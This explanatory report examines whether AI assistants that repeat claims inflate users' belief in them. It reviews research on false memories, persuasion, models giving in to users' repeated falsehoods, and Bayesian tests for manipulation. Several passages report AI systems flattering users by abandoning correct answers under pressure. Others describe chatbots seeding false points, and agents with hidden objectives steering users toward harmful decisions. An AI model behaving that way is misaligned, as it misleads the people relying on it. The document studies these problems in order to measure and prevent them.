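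Assistants pass on false claims that are already circulating. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading tools repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models still gave misinformation about fake images and false stories after it had published articles about them.

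### What the trials have measured

No published randomised trial appears to have varied how often a chatbot states a claim and then measured belief in that claim. The closest experiments vary whether people talk to a chatbot, or whether its replies are honest.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read one of three articles, about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short filler task, some participants read a summary written by GPT-4o, others discussed the article with it, and a control group did neither. The model was either honest or mixed false points in with true ones. All participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

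People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest real ones. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, readers of the misleading summary remembered slightly more false points than the control group. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the summary.

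Repetition may be one reason the conversation had a larger effect than the summary. A false point may have come up several times in the chat, but people also had to think about the article, write about it and read replies to their own remarks. The study measured memory rather than belief, and a person can wrongly recall that an article mentioned a rise in shoplifting without having a view on whether shoplifting rose.

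An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers tested something closer to echoing. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and answered questions about it, five of them misleading. Those questioned by a chatbot built on a language model formed over three times as many immediate false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who answered the misleading questions in a survey. The chatbot could immediately confirm a participant's wrong answer, and the paper suggests that this feedback may have strengthened the false memory. But the conversations also differed from the survey in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

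The persuasion trials are much larger, and they measure belief or agreement directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults exchanged between two and ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a political position. The conversations moved them further than a static message did, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5, or about 10 points compared with 7 on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the GPT-4o effect remained, compared with only about a fifth of the repetition effect in the study by Henderson and colleagues.

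These trials can't be used to measure the effect of repetition because the models gave reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The paper leaves open whether each extra claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or whether people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility resembles taking repetition as a sign of truth, but the claims in these conversations were different from each other, and several different reasons give a person more to go on than one reason repeated.

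*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating assertion from argument. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then got advice on five of them and could change their answers. In the third of four experiments, some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others got only a static hint that named an answer. Conversations persuaded people substantially more than hints. The experiment crossed the form of the advice with its accuracy and with feedback, but did not vary how many times the hint appeared.

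In the same research, participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. People give less weight to unreliable speakers in the laboratory, but this may do little to protect someone who never finds out that the assistant was unreliable.

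The assistant was also more persuasive than human advisers (83 against 65 per cent), but this may be because its arguments were better. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories just as much when participants thought they were talking to a human.

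### When the user does the repeating

Repeating a false statement to an AI model can also change the model's answers. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, from "A square has five sides" to more obscure errors, and put each to seven language models 50 times in a single conversation. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) gives the main results. GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3 per cent of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 per cent, with the other five models in between. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, and by the fiftieth repeat it affirmed 18. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

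According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers ran a second experiment with 33 prompts that escalated from calm disagreement to insults. Most models gave in less often than they had to plain repetition, and GPT-3.5's rate fell from 12.3 to 2.6 per cent. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1 to 22.2 per cent, but its replies were often sarcastic, and the researchers could not always tell whether it had agreed.

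All seven models are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The researchers warn that the versions they tested may be out of date. I would take the study as evidence that testing a model with a single question can miss a weakness that appears later in a conversation, but not as an estimate of how often a current assistant gives in.

Other tests, again mostly of older models, also found that models yield to users. *An Echo Chamber of One* cites a benchmark in which models abandoned a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken belief in 14.66 per cent of cases. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with over 40,000 questions about films and novels, in which Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after the user nudged them.

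Suppose a user says they believe coffee stunts growth, and the assistant disagrees. The user keeps insisting, and after several rounds the assistant agrees, perhaps adding a plausible mechanism. The user now has what looks like independent support for a claim that started as their own.

An assistant's eventual agreement is weaker evidence for a claim the longer the user was prepared to keep insisting. In a hypothetical example, an assistant agrees with a true claim at once, and each round of insistence has a 5 per cent chance of making it agree with a false one. Agreement in the first round is 20 times as likely if the claim is true. But the assistant will agree with a false claim within 20 rounds 64 per cent of the time, so eventual agreement is only about 1.6 times as likely for a true claim. A user who also remembers the earlier refusals should become less confident in the claim, because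 the assistant in this example never refuses a true one.

The loop can also involve other people. The fact-checking network SEE Check describes how an invented condition probably entered the research literature through AI answers. Once a claim appears in articles, assistants can find and cite it there, and a user who checks the source finds a real publication.

### Do an assistant's repeats carry evidence?

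A language model produces its reply word by word, choosing among likely next words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can differ in a fresh session without the earlier conversation. Comparing the two answers gives the user some information about how consistent the model is on that question.

Suppose that, for 100 questions, a model has learned the right answer to 70 and a wrong answer to 10, and gives these answers every time. For the other 20 it makes up a different wrong answer in each session. A single answer is right 70 per cent of the time. If two fresh sessions give the same answer, the question must be one of the 80 with a fixed answer, so the answer is right 70 times out of 80, or about 88 per cent of the time. Further matching sessions add no evidence, because the model repeats its learned errors as consistently as its correct answers. For the same reason, if ten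 friends each ask the same assistant and get the same answer, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a match between two fresh sessions.

Restatement within one conversation is much weaker evidence, because the model's input includes its earlier answer and the model usually stays consistent with it. If the model restated 98 per cent of its right answers and 95 per cent of its wrong ones, a restatement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which would justify raising a reader's confidence in the answer from 70 per cent to just under 71. Experiments on trivia suggest that readers' confidence would rise by much more than that.

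A restatement is stronger evidence if the assistant has rechecked its answer. In the last part of the Arizona study, the researchers showed models their own false answers in a fresh conversation and asked them to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them, while GPT-3.5 corrected only 32 per cent, according to Digital Trends. If GPT-3.5 had stood by every right answer, it would have been about 1.5 times as likely to stand by a right answer as a wrong one (1 / 0.68). This likelihood ratio would have been far higher for the four models that corrected every error. But the models reviewed only wrong answers, so we don't know how many right ones they would have given up.

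### The missing experiment

To isolate repetition, researchers would have to keep the evidence the same and vary only how many times a claim appears. A model left to write freely wouldn't repeat a claim an exact number of times, so they would write the key sentences in advance, let the model handle the rest of the conversation, and then count how often each claim appeared in the transcripts. They would make half the claims false and rotate the claims across conditions, as in any good truth-effect experiment.

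| Condition | What the assistant does | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Single statement | States the claim once in a conversation of fixed length | Claims it never mentions |
| Restatement | States the claim four times in a conversation of the same length | Single statement |
| Stored memory | States the claim once in each of four conversations over a week | Single statement in the last of four conversations |
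| Echo | Repeats a claim that the user has typed, without judging it | A reply that does not repeat the claim |
| Argument | States the claim once and gives three reasons | Single statement |

Half of the participants would ask the question that the claim answers, and half would come across the claim in a conversation about something else. This would show whether repetition has less effect when people want the answer. The argument condition would give a comparison for the size of the effect. If a repeat changed belief a tenth as much as three reasons did, it would be a minor worry.

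The main outcome would be a truth rating from 0 to 100, which some participants would give immediately and others a week later. Participants would also rate statements that follow from the claim, as in Mikell and Powell's study, and make a small paid choice that depends on the claim, without seeing the claim again. They would then estimate how often the assistant had made the claim. In *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022), people read comments on a photograph of a dress whose colour was disputed and were paid to count how many people saw each colour. They overcounted when a comment was repeated, but only by about one on average, even after six repeats. If users of an assistant miscounted by more than that, forgetting would be part of the explanation.

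The study needs a large sample because it compares stating a claim several times with stating it once, rather than with never stating it. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, going from one showing to three added 0.24 points on a six-point scale, perhaps 0.17 of a standard deviation of individual ratings. Repetition may add less when people already trust the assistant, so it would be sensible to plan for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on the 100-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. If each person rated two claims that the assistant had stated once and two that it had stated four times, about 1,050 people would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting that effect. Testing whether the effect differs by the same amount between people who asked and people who did not would take about 4,200 people. Both figures assume that one person's ratings of different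 claims are otherwise unrelated, which a pilot study would have to check. The researchers would also have to correct the false claims at the end.

### Safeguards

An assistant could state a claim once and then refer back to it, for example with "as in the answer above", unless it has something new to add. Developers could check for unnecessary repeats automatically. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding text in news that triggers cognitive biases, has a usable rule for this. Its annotators mark a claim that recurs two or more times in an article, word for word or reworded, but not a return to the same topic. Developers would have to adapt this rule to conversations and allow for summaries that users want.

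An assistant that stores notes needs to record where each claim came from, so that "the user believes that coffee stunts growth" doesn't turn into "coffee stunts growth". The assistant could also judge a claim again in a fresh session before saving it. In the Arizona study, this corrected every error made by four of the seven models, but none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's four errors.

Training can make a model less likely to give in. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) trained a small Llama model on examples of both misleading and corrective persuasion, which raised its accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21 to 76.54 per cent. The corrective examples are essential because a model trained only to resist will also reject a user who is right. A simpler measure is to tell the model in its instructions that it may refuse. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, GPT-4o complied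 with all 50 requests to write misinformation based on a mix-up about drug names, but refused 31 of them once the prompt allowed it to.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a model could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. It also found that telling the model to be accurate, or correcting its claims afterwards, worked as a safeguard.

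Disclaimers look less promising. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading article written by AI influenced readers whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, and a disclaimer had no effect. A warning about AI-generated information lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's specific errors did reduce its influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it completely. A permanent notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes is closer to the disclaimer than to the correction.

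## Would a Bayesian test for manipulation catch influence by repetition?

An assistant can change its users' beliefs by informing them or by manipulating them, so a developer who measures only the change can't tell which happened. A Bayesian test for manipulation tries to separate the two by working out how much of the change the assistant's messages justified.

### How the test works

The evaluator records how strongly a user believes a claim before the conversation, then lists everything the assistant wrote that bears on the claim and gives each message a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines the starting belief and the ratios into a licensed belief, the one a user who reasoned correctly would hold at the end. If the user's actual belief is higher, the evaluator flags the surplus.

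The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes adding the ratio's logarithm. Log-odds are 0 at a belief of 50 per cent, 0.85 at 70 per cent and 2.2 at 90 per cent.

licensed log-odds = starting log-odds + log(ratio of message 1) + log(ratio of message 2) + …

surplus = log-odds of the user's belief at the end − licensed log-odds

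Suppose an undecided user asks whether boiling makes green potatoes safe to eat. An assistant that is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time wrongly answers yes, then repeats the answer in three summaries. The user ends up 76 per cent sure. If the summaries only copy the first answer, the user should be 70 per cent sure. The excess is 6 percentage points, or 1.15 − 0.85 = 0.3 in log-odds.

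The test allows an assistant to have a large influence if it gives good reasons. If an assistant raises the same user's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent with evidence whose likelihood ratio is 19, the evidence justifies the whole increase and there is no surplus.

### Measured beliefs and predicted beliefs

In the potato example, the evaluator learned the final belief by asking the user. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so a developer might prefer to simulate the user with a Bayesian model. But then the model supplies both the user's final belief and the belief that the messages justify, so the surplus is zero for every conversation.

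Under the uninformative-repetition model, the user stays at 70 per cent through all three summaries, so the evaluator sees no influence and passes the assistant. Under the independent-sources model, the user reaches 97 per cent, but the whole rise counts as a response to legitimate evidence, so the assistant passes again. Neither simulated user shows the illusory truth effect, because each can respond to a repeat only as evidence.

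Mixing the models doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator predicts the user's belief with the independent-sources model and sets the norm with the uninformative-repetition model, three summaries produce a surplus of 27 points. That is far more than experiments on repetition suggest, and the evaluator would flag almost every assistant that summarises its answers.

The test can therefore detect repetition only if someone measures real beliefs or predicts them with a model of how people actually respond. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures beliefs. Participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after they either talk to a model or read flip cards without AI. The main measure is whether people who start out opposed to the position that the model or cards promote cross the midpoint of 50, and whether the belief of those who start out neutral or in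 favour strengthens.

Those ratings would include any effect of repetition, but the comparison, like the persuasion trials, can't separate it from the effect of better arguments. The crossing measure would also miss most small effects, since a person who moves from 45 to 49 has not crossed the midpoint.

Reading transcripts for signs of manipulation is easier than measuring beliefs, but it may not work. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used prompts from existing frameworks to detect manipulation in conversations with potentially manipulative models, and found no correlation between what they detected and how far people's beliefs moved. Those conversations involved hidden incentives and emotional appeals, so this finding doesn't show how well a detector would spot repetition, which is easier to count than either.

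### Three cases

The table applies the three Bayesian models to a tutor, an assistant that writes summaries and an assistant that agrees with its user. In each case, the person starts with some belief in a claim and then hears it repeated three times. The credible-source column assumes that each repeat is 1.25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The measured beliefs are invented, with the three repeats together multiplying the odds by about 1.36.

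| Case | Before the repeats | Uninformative-repetition model | Credible-source model | Independent-sources model | Measured belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor repeats a true fact | 70% | 70% | 82% | 97% | 76% |
| An assistant restates a false claim in every summary | 70% | 70% | 82% | 97% | 76% |
| An assistant approvingly echoes the user's own error | 60% | 60% | 75% | 95% | 67% |

An evaluator who uses measured beliefs and takes the uninformative-repetition model as the norm flags all three cases, because people's beliefs moved 6 or 7 points more than that model justifies. Under either of the other models, the evaluator flags none, because beliefs moved less than those models justify. An evaluator who uses predicted beliefs flags no cases under any of the models.

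The first two rows are identical because neither the pupil nor the user knows whether the claim is true. Repetition is ordinary teaching, so a defender of the tutor can fairly object that a test for manipulation should not flag it, but much classroom repetition would pass. Suppose a pupil is 70 per cent sure of a fact on Monday, has half forgotten it by Friday and is 70 per cent sure again after a reminder. There is no surplus, because Bayes' rule assumes a perfect memory and so still gives 70 per cent. Teachers also tend to add reasons and worked examples, which have likelihood ratios of their own.

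In the remaining case, the pupil ends up more confident than the lesson justified. This does little harm when the fact is true, but the pupil would have been just as overconfident if the tutor had been wrong. An evaluator could ignore excess confidence in true claims, but the test would then pass an assistant that repeats only the true claims that suit its owner.

In the summary case, the verdict depends on whether it is rational to trust an assistant's repeats. The evidence easily justifies the user's 76 per cent belief if each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, but not if the ratio is below about 1.11. A developer can check whether an assistant's ratio is above that threshold by asking it many questions with known answers and counting how often its summaries restate the right answers and how often the wrong ones. The evaluator should settle the ratio before measuring any beliefs, since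 a ratio chosen afterwards could be used to excuse almost any result.

The echo case raises the question of whose knowledge should set the norm. Suppose the user assumes that the assistant agrees with 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and justifies a rise in belief from 60 to 82 per cent. If the assistant actually agrees with every true claim and 80 per cent of false ones, the ratio is only 1.25 and justifies a rise to only 65 per cent. A user who ends at 67 per cent has been cautious by the first standard but has raised their belief slightly too far by the second.

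The assistant's real agreement rates are the better standard for judging a developer, because the developer can measure them and the user can't. They also show that the assistant's approval is weaker evidence than users think, a fault that has nothing to do with repetition.

### Is a surplus the same as manipulation?

Definitions of AI manipulation usually include more than an unjustified change in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines it as influence that is designed to bypass a person's reasoning and leaves them worse off relative to whoever uses the AI.

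A summary feature that keeps copying an early mistake leaves a surplus, but it isn't manipulation by either definition. It has no hidden objective, nobody designed it to bypass anyone's reasoning, and nobody gains when a user believes boiled green potatoes are safe. Conversely, an assistant that secretly favours a sponsor could mention only the sponsor's good points, each of them true and a fair reason to buy. Users who couldn't have known what it left out would show no surplus, although the objective was hidden from them.

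The Bayesian test is therefore better described as a test for unjustified influence. An evaluator can follow it up by asking whether anyone stood to gain. Unjustified influence can benefit someone even if nobody planned it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful decisions without instructions on which tactics to use. Such an agent might well use repetition without being told to.

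European law also requires more than a surplus. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The February 2025 text of the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* does not list repetition among its many examples of such techniques, which include images that flash by too quickly to notice, sounds that mask a message, background audio that alters mood, messages tailored to a person's weaknesses and a chatbot that poses as a relative.

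Some of the general wording could still cover influence by repetition. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, and the illusory truth effect is one. They also include influence that people notice but can't resist, and they don't require human intent, since a system may learn such techniques from its training data. They even cover accurate information presented in a misleading way.

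Other parts of the guidelines would exclude most cases of repetition:

- The distortion of behaviour must be substantial. A "minor influence" does not count, which is a problem for an effect that typically moves belief by a few points.
- Manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines treat accidental falsehoods from generative models in a similar way.
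- The harm must be significant, although the cumulative effect of many actions counts when authorities assess it.
- Authorities should read the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

An assistant that kept repeating a dangerous drug dose might meet these conditions. But the legal case would rest mostly on the dose being false, and the repetition would matter mainly because it made the harm more likely.

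The law does share one idea with the test, since authorities judge a technique by its likely effect on an average individual. The guidelines cite *Compass Banca*, a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice under which the average consumer may have cognitive biases. This average person is closer to the participants in truth-effect experiments than to a Bayesian reader. But the guidelines are the European Commission's interpretation. Its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court.

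The effect is also small enough to be hard to detect in practice. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a surplus of 2 points is 0.08 standard deviations. An evaluator would need about 3,300 people in each of two groups for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. An evaluator cannot detect a surplus that small in a single conversation, because one person's ratings vary by more than that by chance, so the test can only judge an assistant across many users.

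A small average shift in belief can still matter across millions of users, particularly if the claim concerns a close vote or a common medicine. Bayes' rule can't determine how much unsupported shift to tolerate, because that is a policy decision.

### Adding an exposure term

An evaluator who can't afford to measure beliefs for every new version of an assistant needs a model that predicts how real people respond to repetition. The simplest repair is to keep Bayes' rule and add a term for exposure:

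predicted log-odds = licensed log-odds + *b* × log(1 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has already encountered the claim, and *b* measures how strongly repetition affects them. The logarithm makes each further exposure add less than the one before. When *n* is 0, the term is zero and the model describes an ordinary Bayesian reader.

The norm has no repetition term, so the predicted surplus is *b* × log(1 + *n*). An evaluator can calculate it just by counting how often the claim appeared and looking up *b*.

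Madhyastha uses the same logarithm in a model of biased memory but with no adjustable strength, so nine repeats always outweigh even the most emotional wording. Adding the term directly to the log-odds lets researchers estimate *b* from experiments.

Suppose three earlier exposures raise belief from 50 to 52 per cent. The log-odds of 52 per cent are 0.080, and log(4) is 1.386, so *b* is 0.080 / 1.386, or about 0.058. For 27 earlier exposures, log(28) is 3.33 and the term is 0.19, raising belief to about 55 per cent. Even 1,000 exposures would raise it only to 60 per cent. A person who started at 45 per cent would still be just below the 50 per cent midpoint after 27 exposures.

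Orchinik and colleagues found a two-point effect after three exposures in their mostly true feed. Other experiments imply very different values. The table is based on the assumptions that rating scales run evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and that belief in new headlines started at 50 per cent in both feeds.

| Experiment | Earlier exposures | Belief, new → repeated | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
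| Orchinik and colleagues, mostly false feed | 3 | 50% → 50.5% | 0.01 |
| Orchinik and colleagues, mostly true feed | 3 | 50% → 52% | 0.06 |
| Pillai and Fazio, headlines that one person shared | 3 | 53% → 56% | 0.09 |
| Henderson and colleagues, trivia after a month | 1 | 52% → 55% | 0.14 |
| Hassan and Barber, trivia after a week | 27 | 53% → 77% | 0.34 |
| Henderson and colleagues, trivia with no delay | 1 | 52% → 63% | 0.67 |
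| Hassan and Barber, trivia after a week | 1 | 53% → 65% | 0.74 |

The values differ about fiftyfold. Three repeats would move the potato user from 70 per cent to 72 per cent with a *b* of 0.058, and to 87 per cent with a *b* of 0.74. An evaluator who used a value from the wrong kind of experiment could therefore miss a serious problem or report one that doesn't exist. Experiments with headlines give much smaller values than those with trivia, and a claim from a trusted assistant may not resemble either.

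The two rows for Hassan and Barber come from the same participants, so *b* should be the same in both. A *b* of 0.74 would put belief at 93 per cent after 27 exposures, but the measured figure was 77 per cent, because the participants' ratings levelled off sooner than a logarithm does. The formula also leaves out time, although the two rows for Henderson and colleagues show the effect fading.

The effect of repetition also depends on how often each user has already seen the claim in the news or heard it from friends, which nobody can count. With a *b* of 0.058, three repeats add 2 points for an undecided person who has never met the claim, but about 0.2 points for one who has already met it 20 times. An evaluator who knows only the transcript will therefore overstate the assistant's contribution for familiar claims.

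An average *b* also hides differences between people. If a fifth of users had a *b* of 0.29 and the rest had a *b* of zero, the average would still be 0.058. After 27 exposures, the susceptible fifth would have moved from 50 to 72 per cent, and everyone else would have stayed at 50. A split this extreme is unlikely, since 85 per cent of the participants in the study by Henderson and colleagues rated repeated statements higher. But milder differences are likely, and a developer who cares about the most susceptible users needs to know how much *b* varies, not just its average.

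The exposure term treats the tutor and the false summary alike. An evaluator still has to check separately whether the repeated claim is true.

### Language models as simulated readers

An evaluator could have a language model play the user, instead of using a formula, and ask it at the end how true the claim seems. Unlike a Bayesian model, it might have learned from its training text to respond to repetition as people do.

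*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 British participants with 1,000 simulated by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. The model has no memory between requests, so the researchers included its earlier ratings in the second request.

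For a statement that would otherwise get a middling truth rating, repetition added 0.26 points on a six-point scale for people and 0.54 for the model. In both groups, it did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance, or truth ratings when participants had already rated the same statement for truth. The model thus matched the human results both where the effect occurred and where it didn't, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a single positive result. But the model's effect was twice as large, so a test that used it as the reader would have overstated the influence of repetition.

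Some of the model's initial truth ratings were also odd. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average rating of 2.0, while the model gave it 6.0, the maximum. In a second study, Griffin and colleagues simulated an earlier experiment on news articles, which had 7,286 participants in 15 countries. In the original experiment, an article that blamed immigrants for economic decline was slightly less persuasive than a neutral one, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. This had surprised the original researchers. The model reproduced the result, but with a difference of 0.93 points. Its persuasion ratings also varied only about half as much as people's, so such simulated readers would understate the differences between users that an evaluator most needs to see.

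Text-davinci-003 is long out of use, and results from newer models differ from its results and from one another. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated that post's claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the repeated claims scored.

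| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret Gemma's results as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, the tendency to rate familiar things higher in general. They find a small truth effect in Llama, though its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's changes in truth and importance ratings were indistinguishable from zero.

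The choice of simulated reader could therefore decide the result of the test. An evaluator who used GPT-5-nano would pass an assistant that repeats false claims, much as the uninformative-repetition model does, while one who used Gemma would flag it. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma as the closest match to people, but they didn't run their feeds on human participants, so they can't show that a rise of 0.98 matches the size of the effect in people. Griffin's participants didn't rate repeated statements higher for sentiment, but Gemma rated them 0.70 higher.

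Differences between feeds explained about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, roughly the same share as differences between statements. When the researchers gave a model the same feed again, its ratings were almost identical, even at a setting that should make its answers more random. Running the same model a thousand times on one conversation is therefore more like asking one reader repeatedly than surveying a thousand readers.

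All four models are small, and Bouleimen and colleagues chose them partly for speed. Larger models might imitate people better, but the researchers note that safety training may suppress human-like biases in them. A model that stands in for an assistant's users has to make the mistakes people make, even though developers want the assistant itself to have good judgement.

An evaluator who wants to use a simulated reader could first repeat Griffin's comparison with the chosen model, giving people and the model the same statements and conditions. In one condition, both should judge truth at first reading. If the model still shows the effect there, it is responding to something other than what influences people. The evaluator would have to repeat the comparison whenever the model changed.
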